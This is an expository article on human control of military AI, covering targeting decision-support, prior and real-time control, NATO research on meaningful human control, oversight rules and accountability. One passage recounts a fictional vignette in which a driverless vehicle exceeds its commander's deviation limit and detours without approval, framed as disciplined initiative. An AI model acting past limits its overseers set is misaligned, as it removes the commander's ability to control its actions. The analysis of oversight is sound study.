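# Team Training and Agile Command and Control in the Human Control of AI

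## Human control of AI as an organisational task

Human control of AI is people's ability to steer what an AI system does and to prevent effects they do not want. Engineers usually approach it by adding displays, explanations and stop functions to the software. Researchers in defence, and to a lesser degree in aviation and medicine, have also studied the organisation around the people who use the software. That organisation includes command and control (C2), the arrangements for assigning decisions, sharing information and directing people and machines. C2 is agile when the organisation can recognise which arrangement a situation needs and change to it in time. Human control also depends on training, whether for individuals, crews or people who work with machines as teammates.

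In an invented case, an intelligence analyst in a military headquarters is formally responsible for approving or refusing a building that her software recommends as a target, and she has 30 seconds to decide. Her screen shows a map and a score, but not the images or intercepts behind the score. She expects her superiors to blame her if she refuses and the building turns out to house an enemy command post, and she has never seen anyone held accountable for an approval. Better software could show her the evidence, but it could not by itself slow the pace her headquarters has set, change what her superiors punish, or give her the practice from which she might learn when the tool tends to err.

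Her tool is a decision-support system, which is software that gives people assessments, options or recommendations but leaves the formal decision to them. Armed forces already rely on such systems. According to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Palantir's Maven Smart System, running Anthropic's model Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran at a pace that was inconceivable five years earlier. The article is an opinion piece, but it draws a useful distinction. A fire-and-forget missile carries out a decision that a person has already made, whereas a decision-support system enters while the person is still forming the judgement. It can therefore weaken human control even if it fires no weapon itself. Experts discussed this erosion of control at REAIM, the intergovernmental summit on responsible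 military AI. The Asser Institute's *Decision support systems and human machine interaction REAIM session report* lists among their questions why the debate should extend beyond autonomous weapons.

The analyst and her software form a human-machine team, a group of people and AI systems that depend on each other's work to reach a common goal. The term describes how they divide the work. It does not make the software a moral agent, and people are still accountable for a bad strike.

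Command and control determines whether the analyst may refuse on her own authority, whom she can ask for a second look, which other reports she receives, and how quickly her refusal reaches the unit that would strike. Allies may not have agreed even on the question of authority. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) describes two NATO members that operate the same kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to attacking it) under different national thresholds for permitting a lethal action. Oktenli argues that NATO has largely succeeded in making allied machines work together but has not settled whose threshold applies when a system proposes an attack faster than a person can meaningfully review it. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system.

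### Control in, on and before the loop

Writers on military AI often describe the human role by its place in a control loop. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about the war in Ukraine, gives the usual definitions for weapons. With a human in the loop, a person must authorise force before the system applies it. With a human on the loop, the system acts without authorisation while a person supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody authorises, supervises or intervenes.

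The analyst's case shows that being in the loop guarantees little. The main worry in the Cipher Brief article is that armed forces may keep a human in the loop in name only, once there are more targets than any operator can review. The article also reports that Ukrainian officials credited drones with more than 80 per cent of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025, and that one brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week. A commander with such losses has strong reasons to hand more of the work to machines.

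In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory list circumstances in which real-time supervision from on the loop may be impossible or unwise. An enemy or the terrain may cut communications. The system may have to respond faster than a person can, as in the close-in defence of a ship or base. There may be more systems than people can watch, or more information than they can process.

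In such cases, people can exercise only prior control, which means setting limits, conditions and abort criteria before the system acts. Commanders can restrict when and where a system operates and what it may do. They can also decide in advance how it will respond to particular situations. Automated air defences have long worked this way, completing engagements without human intervention within narrow parameters that people chose beforehand.

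Under prior control, the analyst's commander might decide before the shift that the software may nominate only certain kinds of object in a certain district, and that any building within 200 metres of a clinic goes to a legal adviser, who has no time limit. The analyst would then have far fewer and easier decisions to make in her 30 seconds. The difficult work would fall to the people who write the limits. Boardman and McNeish point out that prior control is meaningful only if those people account for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies that could arise, which requires foreseeing them. Prior control also spreads responsibility over more people, in more places and at earlier dates, so the organisation must keep track of who decided what.

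Some scholars would place control even earlier, in the system's design. Boardman and McNeish cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who regards this as more stringent than control during use, because it does not assume that an operator who can intervene also understands why the system behaves as it does. This is a fair objection to relying on the analyst alone. But a designer cannot know in which district, against which enemy or under which rules of engagement the software will be used, so commanders and operators still have much to decide.

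### Six dimensions of human control

Since the late 2010s, NATO researchers have tried to describe "control" in a way that engineers and commanders can examine. In their working description, people make "informed choices in sufficient time" to influence an AI-based system, either to bring about a desired effect or to prevent an undesired immediate or future one. Boardman and McNeish credit this description to HFM-330, a research group under NATO's Human Factors and Medicine panel. The same wording appears in *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control*, a set of slides by van Diggelen (2019), a Dutch member of the group, so it dates back at least to the exploratory team that preceded HFM-330. In the slides, van Diggelen places it between the view that battle had become too fast for human involvement and the view that humans should control every individual attack and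 fully autonomous weapons should be banned.

The exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, also identified six dimensions of control.

| Dimension | What it measures | The analyst's position |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How far the person can choose among all the available courses of action | She can approve or refuse. She cannot ask for a delay, and the blame she expects makes refusal costly |
| Ability to affect the system | How far the person can change its behaviour, live or by setting bounds in advance | She can block one recommendation. She cannot change what the software looks for |
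| Time | Whether the person can take in the information, decide and act soon enough | She has 30 seconds for all of it |
| Understanding of the situation | Whether the person's picture of events is accurate enough for an informed choice | She does not know who is in the building now, or what other units have reported about it |
| Understanding of the system | Whether the person grasps the source, quality and accuracy of its information and the reasons for its advice | She sees a score and no sources |
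| Ability to predict the system | How well the person can foresee its behaviour in different circumstances | Nobody has shown her how it performs on old imagery or in crowded districts |

The team treated all six as matters of degree that change during an operation. It gave no formula for combining them, and the working description suggests that adding them up would mislead, because a choice has to be both informed and timely. An analyst with a perfect display but only two seconds to look at it has no more control than one with an hour and a blank screen.

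A software designer can fix some of the analyst's deficits, most obviously the missing sources. Her organisation is largely responsible for the others. Her headquarters sets the tempo, and her superiors decide whether "ask for a second look" is a permitted answer and what happens after a refusal. Whether reports from other units reach her depends on how the organisation shares information. To learn to predict the tool, she needs practice with it, including on cases it gets wrong.

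Boardman and McNeish report that HFM-330 tried to make the dimensions testable by drafting requirements that a project could write into a system's specification. The draft requirement on time calls for a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for an appropriately trained person to understand the situation, understand the system's state, predict its behaviour, make a decision and carry it out. Each project must replace the words in square brackets with a measurable value and devise an acceptance test, probably with real users in a live or simulated setting. In the analyst's case, the test would measure how often people like her can complete all five steps in 30 seconds.

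The phrase "appropriately trained" appears under all six dimensions. A system may therefore meet its requirement when experienced analysts use the interface but fail it when the night shift does, even though the code has not changed. One of the drafts requires suitable training environments, in which personnel can learn a system's behaviour, capabilities and limitations under the conditions they should expect. None of the drafts defines how much training is appropriate. Kwik, a legal scholar whom Boardman and McNeish cite, argues more broadly that meaningful human control is too ambiguous, and has too little unifying theory, to serve well as a tool of law or policy.

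### Meaningful control and effective control

NATO's researchers distinguish two reasons for wanting people in control. Meaningful human control concerns compliance with legal and ethical obligations, while effective human control concerns system performance and military success. The working description covers both, since a "desired effect" may be lawful or merely successful. It leaves out accountability, although most accounts of meaningful control require that people be able to make informed choices in time and answer for the effects.

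Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, use dogs to illustrate the difference between effective and meaningful control. A drug dealer may have effective control of his attack dog, which does what he wants, but they would not call that control meaningful. A well-selected and well-trained police dog is effective too, and its handler works within the purposes and limits that society sets for the police.

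The analyst's headquarters can also have effective control without meaningful control, or the reverse. Suppose that the software is right 95 times in 100 and that the analysts approve everything within five seconds. The headquarters strikes quickly and usually hits what it meant to hit, but no analyst has made an informed choice about any of the five errors. If every analyst instead had an hour and the full evidence, their decisions would be well informed, but many mobile targets would be gone before they decided. A trial that records only speed and hits therefore gives evidence about effective control. To assess meaningful control, it would also have to record whether people noticed the wrong recommendations, whether they could stop them in time, and whether anyone could later establish who had decided.

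### Three conditions in the organisation

HFM-322, a NATO workshop held in 2021, grouped the organisational conditions for meaningful human control under readiness and training, organisational design, and culture. Boardman and McNeish give a longer list of measures across the life of a system, from regulation and procurement to testing, and several of these are specific examples of what the workshop's headings cover.

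They want personnel in every role that touches the deployment and use of AI, including commanders, to be trained in how the systems behave and where their limits lie. An analyst who knows the tool's weaknesses gains little if the officer who sets the 30-second limit does not know them. Organisational design covers command structures, doctrine, rules of engagement and clear lines of accountability for what AI systems do. Culture includes support for accountability and responsibility, and ways of reporting mistakes and losses of control so that the organisation can deal with them promptly. The analyst who expects blame for refusing lacks that support, and she would probably also hesitate to report that she had approved something she did not understand.

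These conditions take effect at different times. Boardman and McNeish reproduce a framework by Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues that sorts measures by layer (governance, socio-technical and technical) and by period (before, during and after deployment). Training and the allocation of functions come before deployment, rules of engagement and command structures apply during it, and incident analysis and a review of the training follow it. A headquarters that trains its analysts once and never reviews the course after an error has no measures for the period after deployment.

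The workshop also called for agility in command and control, because human control has to adjust to the operational environment, to the command structure and to AI systems that themselves adapt. An arrangement in which the analyst refers doubtful buildings to a legal adviser may work well on a quiet day, but it breaks down when the link to the adviser fails or when recommendations arrive by the hundred. The headquarters then needs another arrangement that its people already know, such as tighter limits on what the software may propose, or a standing authority for analysts to refuse without giving reasons. Boardman and McNeish consider such rapid reassessment during an operation difficult but necessary.

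*Team Training and Agile Command and Control in the Human Control of AI* also warns that an organisation may control each AI system and still lose control of the whole, because systems, people and human-machine teams interact in unplanned ways. For example, ten analysts may each review their own recommendations carefully while a planning tool combines them into a strike schedule that no one examines.

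These conditions are based on expert judgement. The participants in such workshops know the systems and the services well, and their conditions agree with common sense, but the workshops do not compare headquarters that meet the conditions with headquarters that do not. Boardman and McNeish themselves say that significant further work is needed on specific methods. The executive summary of the NATO Science and Technology Organization symposium to which they contributed calls for robust metrics of meaningful human control, which suggests that researchers did not yet have adequate ones.

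### The HFM-330 report

The research group's final report is NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, dated December 2025, which NATO released on 14 January 2026. Its first chapter classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several) and whether they act on the system directly or indirectly. Who exercises control matters most for organisations. Control is distributed when the analyst gives her approval within limits her commander has set, after a legal adviser has reviewed the exceptions and a trainer has taught her the tool's weaknesses. Its quality then depends on how well these people's work fits together.

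The chapter also separates AI by generation, from planning and search algorithms to deep learning and then generative AI. This matters for training because an operator can learn the rules of a planning algorithm much as she would learn a procedure, whereas the behaviour of a generative model is harder to reduce to teachable rules.

The group proposes 17 methods for securing meaningful human control. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, they range from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and organisational training. Organisational training is therefore a method in its own right, alongside engineering. The group presents the 17 methods as possible approaches and a basis for further research, and stresses that no universal solution exists. A headquarters that wanted to fix the analyst's position would find options among them, but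 would have to decide for itself which to adopt first.

The group uses what it calls a holistic bowtie model to relate the methods to one another. Flemisch and colleagues, several of whom belonged to HFM-330, describe its aim in their 2024 chapter. The model places meaningful human control at the centre of a map and connects the small system of one person and one machine with the organisation, the society and the wider environment around it. Part of their argument is an analogy with horses. Bit and reins give the rider an interface, but people also needed training, mutual understanding and trust before they could make real use of the animal. The map helps a planner see that a change at one level, such as a new rule of engagement, alters what an operator can do at another. It helps organise the problem but does not predict how much control a given change would add.

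### What the rules require of overseers

Legislators and defence ministries have begun to require trained human oversight of AI in their rules. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed example, but it exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not protect the analyst. It does cover her civilian counterparts, such as a border officer or a hospital doctor who acts on a high-risk system's advice.

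Article 4 originally obliged providers and deployers (the organisations that supply AI systems and those that use them) to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The EU softened this duty in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Council approved on 29 June (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Organisations must now take measures that support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Mondaq's legal briefing *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* concludes that companies should document their training programmes but need not certify anyone's competence. A firm could therefore comply without finding out whether its staff can recognise a bad AI recommendation.

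Articles 14 and 26(2) set further requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14, in the Act as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. These duties are divided between software and organisation as in the analyst's case, because the provider builds the means of refusal and the deployer must supply a person who is able and entitled to use them.

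Neither article sets a minimum review time, the content or length of training, or a test of competence, and neither expressly protects an overseer who refuses a recommendation that later proves correct. The 2026 amendments postponed the obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices. In *AI Act* (2026), its notice announcing the vote, the European Parliament presented the amendments as keeping the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach.

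The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapon systems, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires the military services to establish training, doctrine and procedures, and to review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including under enemy interference. This comes closer than the EU's text to specifying what training should achieve. However, the directive does not define the appropriate level of judgement, and because it covers weapon systems, it may not apply to a stand-alone tool that only recommends targets to an analyst.

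The United Kingdom's 2022 policy, quoted by Boardman and McNeish, describes the ability to exercise human judgement over the outcomes of AI systems as "essential" and states that the level of control will vary with context and capability. It calls for a clear and consistent account of how people exercise control and of the limits of that control. A British headquarters would therefore have to explain how its analyst controls the software and where that control ends. The policy does not specify how many seconds she needs, or who must change the arrangement if 30 seconds is too short. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, which turns the policy into duties for defence organisations, including appointing senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI.

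## Dividing decision authority between people and AI

A commander who brings an AI system into a headquarters may let it make some decisions itself, such as which route a drone takes. More often, the system passes information between people, or ranks it so that a person sees only some of the options. The organisation chart can stay the same in either case. An analyst who has 30 seconds to approve a building has the same formal authority as her predecessor had before the software arrived, but the software now selects the buildings she sees. Colleagues used to make that selection, and her predecessor could ask them why they had chosen a building.

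The software therefore plays a part in serious decisions even when it isn't authorized to make them. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines a moral decision as any decision that affects human values such as physical integrity, privacy or freedom, including a decision to hold back or to delegate. The paper finds such decisions throughout the chain of command and cites an analysis that divides the chain into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack.

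*Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, concludes that final human approval comes too late. By the time a person decides whether to approve a strike, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person can choose only from the remaining options. Yet if people had to approve every intermediate step, the system would lose the speed for which the armed forces bought it.

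Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe several established ways for commanders to control human subordinates. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, including routes, risks and resources. Military lawyers also review the rules of engagement. These methods sometimes fail. Madison and colleagues recount how an American aircraft attacked a Marine unit at Nasiriyah in 2003 after communication broke down, and how US forces bombed a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing 42 people. The researchers expect AI to help headquarters make more and better decisions, but warn that people could end up supervising outputs they do not understand well enough to challenge.

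### How SAS-143 treated machine collaborators

NATO's research group SAS-143 studied command and control for operations that span several domains, such as land, air and cyberspace, and one of its four subgroups focused on machines. The group's 2018 conference briefing, *Agile Multi-Domain C2*, defines a "non-human intelligent collaborator" as an artificial entity that acts autonomously while working with people and other machines towards an objective. It must understand complex ideas relevant to the activity, adapt to its surroundings, and have task, social and team skills. The analyst's software would not qualify, since it ranks buildings but takes no part in her deliberations.

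The briefing lists hypotheses, all marked partial and preliminary, about what happens when commanders give decision rights to machine collaborators. Several concern the command and control (C2) approach, which researchers describe by who holds decision rights, who interacts with whom and how widely information spreads. One hypothesis is that delegating decision rights to machines, however many, does not change where an approach falls on these three dimensions. Others are that delegation makes an approach more agile, and that it makes an operation more efficient while events go to plan but less efficient once the situation changes.

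The last two suppositions are in tension, because agility matters most when the situation changes. They could both be true, since machines might cope badly with a surprise but free enough people to reorganise the headquarters in response. For defensive cyber operations in heavily contested networks, the group went further and proposed that delegation to machines is required. It left open whether people would accept such delegation, whether they could intervene in time, and whether commanders would understand what the machines would do.

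The group had begun experiments on coordination among four organisations, but the briefing contains no results on machine collaborators. C2COE, NATO's centre of excellence for command and control, has since announced the final report. The announcement describes a study of harmonisation, meaning the arrangements that help separate organisations avoid conflicts and support one another, and does not mention machine collaborators. The 2018 hypotheses are useful as a list of things to test, but they are not evidence for delegation.

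### Five patterns of control

A headquarters that wants to delegate needs a more exact description of who hands what to whom. Team design patterns provide this through reusable descriptions of how people and machines divide work and pass decisions to each other. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) set out five such patterns. They classify control by what people direct (a machine's actions, its goals or a joint activity), when they direct it and how many actors share the work. Three options under each heading give 27 combinations, from which they chose the five that match the military systems most often debated.

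In real-time control, such as flying a small reconnaissance quadcopter, one operator makes decisions during the action and the machine responds immediately. The operator needs situation awareness, which is an accurate understanding of what is happening around the machine. The paper extends this to include awareness of the people each course of action would affect. Control fails if the link drops, events move faster than the operator can react, or the workload becomes too great.

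Distributed real-time control gives the same task to a crew. The pilot and sensor operator of a Reaper drone sit together in a ground station, while a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst may contribute from elsewhere. No single member needs to understand the whole situation, but the crew together must. The crew would lose control if the intelligence analyst knew there were children in a courtyard and the sensor operator wasn't told before the missile was launched.

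In the pattern for prior control, people may give the machine precise instructions hours or even days before it acts. One example is the Harpy, a munition that circles for up to two hours looking for a radar with a particular signature and then attacks it. The user has to predict only those two hours, and the weapon is not meant for unpredictable places such as cities. Prior control requires what Van Diggelen et al. call anticipatory awareness, the ability to imagine the situations that the machine will meet. They describe a drone whose operator has planned a route that avoids a village's sacred buildings. If the drone meets a funeral procession that the operator did not foresee, the operator may have lost meaningful control even though nothing has malfunctioned.

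Goal-based control also takes place in advance, but the person sets a goal and the machine selects the actions. A driver who enters a destination into a navigation system can do this safely because she knows roughly how such systems choose roads. She needs to understand the system's behaviour, but not its code. The paper contrasts her with the user of the fictional weapon in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 campaign video in which tiny drones use photographs of people's faces to hunt them. That user would have to know how the drone responds to bystanders, lookalikes and half-hidden faces. Van Diggelen and colleagues doubt that any operator could know this, and judge the weapon insufficiently controllable.

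In the most complex pattern, human-machine teaming, people and machines adjust to each other throughout the task. Two soldiers might search a house with two dog-shaped robots that scout ahead and report what they find. The soldiers can leave the robots alone for a while but must be ready to step in. They also need justified trust, which grows only with experience of working together. Control fails when their trust isn't based on that experience. Van Diggelen and his co-authors considered this pattern a goal for the future, because the AI of the time showed only elementary team behaviour. Better models may remove the technical obstacle, but soldiers would still need time to learn when they can trust a particular robot.

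The paper recommends a more complex pattern only where there is a compelling reason for it. Commanders have more reason to use prior or goal-based control when live supervision is impractical or they need radio silence, but unpredictability and high risk favour having a person watch and decide. A city battle under heavy jamming can involve all of these conditions, and none of the patterns suits it well, so the responsible choice will sometimes be not to deploy the system.

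### Deciding in advance

In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues explain that prior control, or deciding early, gives people time to deliberate but little accurate information about the situation. During the event, people have that information but may not have time to deliberate. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

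Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, proposes that a commander make the early decisions in an "advance control directive", which would authorise what an autonomous system may do while nobody can reach it or keep up with it. It resembles the advance care directive in medicine, which records the treatments a patient would refuse once she can no longer speak for herself. The directive would describe the system, its operating conditions, the missions and limits the commander authorises, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also divide responsibility between manufacturer and commander, set procedures for safety and for recovering damaged machines, and specify what the system must record for later review.

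Under Devitt's proposal, signing the directive would make a commander responsible only if she decided freely, knew the relevant facts and was capable of the reasoning involved. Incomplete or slanted information would undermine the directive, just as it undermines a patient's consent. Commanders would therefore prepare in simulations with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. Trainers would slow down a simulated cyber defence that acts faster than people can think, so that the commander could work through each choice. They would speed up a long undersea patrol so that its few important events came close enough together to hold her attention. Senior officers would have to understand, at least in summary, the directive for every system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

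Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. There is plentiful evidence that advance care directives do not improve the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life are complicated and change quickly with the patient's condition. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few acceptable functions, and that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind about the agreement. This resolves only part of the difficulty, because a directive also fails when circumstances change, and a battlefield changes at least as fast as an illness. Devitt presents the directive as a method for nations to develop and reports no trial of it.

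Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, adopt Devitt's phrase but propose a looser form of command. They apply mission command to machines. In this style of command, superiors state the intent and subordinates choose how to achieve it. Devitt's commander authorises a set of bounded actions, whereas theirs states a purpose, priorities and limits and leaves the machine to work out the rest.

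"Team Training and Agile Command and Control in the Human Control of AI" illustrates the division of decision authority with a fictional casualty evacuation. An officer orders a driverless ground vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and he picks the middle one, which is partly hidden and moderately fast. He puts concealment before speed and tells the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. Dust then makes the vehicle slow down, which it may decide alone because the delay is only 2 to 3 per cent. Later, a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the officer does not get through at first, and it takes the detour without his approval. He approves it once the notification reaches him.

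Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as an example of disciplined initiative, the freedom to depart from a plan to serve its intent. A critic could object that the machine exceeded the one numerical limit its commander had set. The order lacked instructions for a failed radio link, which a good advance control directive would have included. When a human subordinate fills such a gap, the commander can rely on years of common training and a shared professional culture. The vehicle in the story has certification and a clear order, and the reader has to assume that it weighs life, cover and delay as the officer would.

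Much of the argument depends on that assumption. Hepworth and colleagues use the vignette and a review of recent research to conclude that machines can meet several principles of mission command, including commander's intent and disciplined initiative, for which Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no". They agree with Bunker that mutual trust does not apply, because the machine cannot trust the officer. The vignette is fictional, so the machine's success in it does not show that machines can meet the other principles. The paper does call for extensive joint training in which commanders learn a system's limits, and that training would be the natural place to test whether the system interprets an intent correctly.

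The proposal in Breaking Defense would write the commander's intent into the software as mathematics. It separates a system's behaviour into components by how quickly they change, from slow ones such as intent and policy to fast ones such as reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each component of the autonomous activity, A(f), to produce the system's final behaviour, S(f). Human choices would then influence every step, not only the last. But a lower weight only makes a behaviour weaker or rarer, whereas a rule against striking within 200 metres of a clinic has to hold every time. The article also mentions structured constraints but does not explain how a legal rule would become one.

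### One strike under three arrangements

In the report of NATO's HFM-322 workshop, Miller proposes a map for comparing ways to divide decision authority between people and AI. The map plots the organisation's structure, the context and who holds decision authority, and marks regions of strong, medium and weak human control. Planners can use it to track a decision as it moves between regions.

Suppose the analyst's software reports a rocket launcher in a walled yard and predicts it will leave in ten minutes. A reconnaissance team 800 metres away can see the gate. An hour ago, another unit reported that families were sheltering next door.

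Under a centralised arrangement, one commander at corps headquarters approves every strike along the front. He has a lawyer and the software's engineers beside him, but he must decide on 40 recommendations in the same ten minutes, which gives him 15 seconds for each. Under a coordinated arrangement, a brigade commander decides after consulting corps and the reconnaissance team. The consultation takes six of the ten minutes and leaves her four to decide. Under an edge arrangement, the most decentralised kind, the leader of the reconnaissance team decides within limits that corps has published, and all units can read each other's reports. NATO SAS-065, an earlier research group, associated more mature forms of command and control with more frequent interaction and greater shared awareness, and the edge arrangement depends on both.

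The ratings below apply the six dimensions of control to the person who decides. They are judgements about an invented case.

| Dimension | Centralised: corps commander | Coordinated: brigade commander | Edge: team leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | High. He can use any weapon on the front, wait or refuse | Medium. She can wait or refuse, but has only the brigade's weapons | Medium. He can wait or refuse, but has one weapon within reach |
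| Ability to affect the system | High. The engineers can change what it looks for | Medium. She can tighten its limits in her own area | Low. He can only reject a recommendation |
| Time | Low. 15 seconds | Medium. Four minutes | High. Almost ten minutes |
| Understanding of the situation | Low. He sees the whole front, but has no time to read either report on the yard | High. Both reports reach her | High while the network works. He sees the gate and can read about the families |
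| Understanding of the system | High. The engineers can explain its sources | Medium. One of her staff has taken the course | Low. His tablet shows a score |
| Ability to predict the system | High. He has seen hundreds of its results | Medium. She has seen dozens | Low. He has seen three |

As authority moves outward, the person who decides has more time and understands the yard better, but has less influence over the software, knows less about how it works, has less experience of its errors and has fewer weapons to choose from. The corps commander's high ratings are less useful than they appear, because he cannot question an engineer in 15 seconds. The team leader has time to think, but he may not know that the software often mistakes water tankers for launchers.

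Small changes in the facts would alter the ratings. If the queue held one recommendation instead of 40, the corps commander could read both reports and would probably be the best person to decide. If the enemy jammed the network, the team leader would still see the gate but would never learn about the families. Practice with the software could raise the team leader's two lowest knowledge-based ratings but would not change his authority. On Miller's map, the centralised decision would move from strong towards weak control as the queue lengthened, even though nobody had changed an order. Planners would still have to draw the boundaries between the map's regions.

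The example also shows a limit of the hypothesis that machines do not change an approach's position. Corps could give the strike decision to an armed drone above the yard instead of the team leader. Authority would be just as far from the centre, and the approach's position on the three axes might be the same. But no person would decide during those ten minutes, so human control would depend entirely on what corps had foreseen when it set the drone's limits.

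### Where authority should lie

AI strengthens the case for central decisions. Commanders have often delegated because they could not see what their subordinates saw, and software can now combine reports from a whole front on one display. Central authority also makes it easier to stop two units from striking the same target, or to hold fire during negotiations. Madison and colleagues hope that intelligent systems will help maintain unity of effort across formations. However, Hepworth and colleagues observe that the growth of digital information is pushing armed forces towards decentralisation, because no single place can absorb it all. An enemy can also attack the communication links that a distant commander depends on. And if the software that assembles the commander's view omits something, that information may be missing from every decision the commander makes.

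People who favor delegating decisions argue that the right choice depends on local context. The 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues retells a case from Afghanistan in which Taliban fighters fire from the roof of an apartment building that may hold civilians. The American soldiers can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. General principles of war give them little guidance, and a small local detail could change the right answer. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, where using a detailed phased plan instead of mission orders nearly led to disaster. Both examples support giving more authority to people near the event. They are much weaker support for giving it to machines, because a drone over the apartment building can film the scene but may lack the knowledge to interpret it.

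Cummings, an engineer who works on human interaction with automation, would have authorities certify the combination of people and machine before it is used. Her reason is that a formal right to intervene protects no one if tactical engagements move too fast for anyone to intervene usefully. The advantage of certification is that examiners can measure how often the combination makes mistakes and compare it with people working unaided. However, conditions in use may differ from those in the test. Devitt imagines a sensor that is 95 per cent confident that it has found an enemy truck when the enemy has put up cardboard cut-outs to deceive it. van Diggelen and colleagues add that a certifying agency is far from the eventual attack and does not know its particulars, so its approval cannot replace a moral decision about that attack. The certificate would also need renewal when the software changes,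 and arguably when an untrained crew takes over.

Tsamados and colleagues question the idea of a human supervisor who stands outside the system. They argue for treating control as the product of collaboration among several human and artificial agents, especially where a system's behaviour is not fully predictable. This fits the analyst, who already shares the work with engineers, reconnaissance teams and the software that ranks her targets. It also draws attention to practice, communication and roles. Hepworth and colleagues similarly rely on controls and norms across a whole team.

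Shared agency becomes dangerous if people take it to mean shared responsibility with a machine. In the 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and his co-authors insist that people make all the moral decisions in a human-machine team, although machines may carry them out. They admit the boundary is unclear. A guided torpedo carries out a human decision, but an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has room to interpret its orders. Soldiers may also believe that machines have motives. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function, while the platoon believes it has grown fond of him. They also report a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where the machine gave directions.

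The four positions answer partly different questions, and a headquarters can combine them. Certification suits a missile defence that has seconds to act against a narrow class of targets. It is a poor fit for the strike on the yard, because the decisive fact is an hour old and concerns the neighbours. For that strike, the coordinated arrangement seems the best starting point, with the team leader authorised to refuse if the link fails. Comparative trials would give a firmer basis for the choice than these examples.

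### Who answers for the result

If the missile killed the families next door, investigators would probably turn first to the person who approved the strike. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the danger that the person nearest to an automated system will absorb the blame for its failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, even if she had little control over the system. In the 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that unexpectedly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver, who takes the blame even though the car's design never gave her enough time or awareness to intervene.

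The analyst with 30 seconds and no sources is in the same position. Devitt would excuse her because, in Devitt's view, people are not responsible for a decision when their diminished role has deprived them of autonomy, situational awareness and the capacity to act. But Devitt also writes that a commander who gives in to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence, has abdicated her duty. An investigator would have to separate the two cases. An analyst who had an hour, the images and permission to refuse, but approved without looking, would deserve blame. The analyst with 30 seconds would have a strong defence, and the investigator should ask who set her time limit.

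That inquiry is soon complicated by the problem of many hands, which is that it's hard to hold any one person responsible for something many people contributed to. An engineer chose the training data, a staff officer set the tempo, a lawyer approved the rules, and the unit that heard about the families filed its report in the wrong place. Each made a small and perhaps defensible decision. The problem grows as control becomes less direct. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass note that adding controllers makes it harder to designate a responsible person, and that goal-based control and teaming give people more opportunity to evade responsibility.

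Hepworth and colleagues reply that the term "accountability gap" is misleading, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a system. They would hold the military unit accountable through its existing doctrine and regulations. The chain exists, but it does not determine how much each person in it should answer for. Unit-level accountability can lead to better procedures, compensation or the removal of a commander. But it can also let every individual blame the unit, which is the problem of many hands again, and it does not fit criminal courts, which try individuals.

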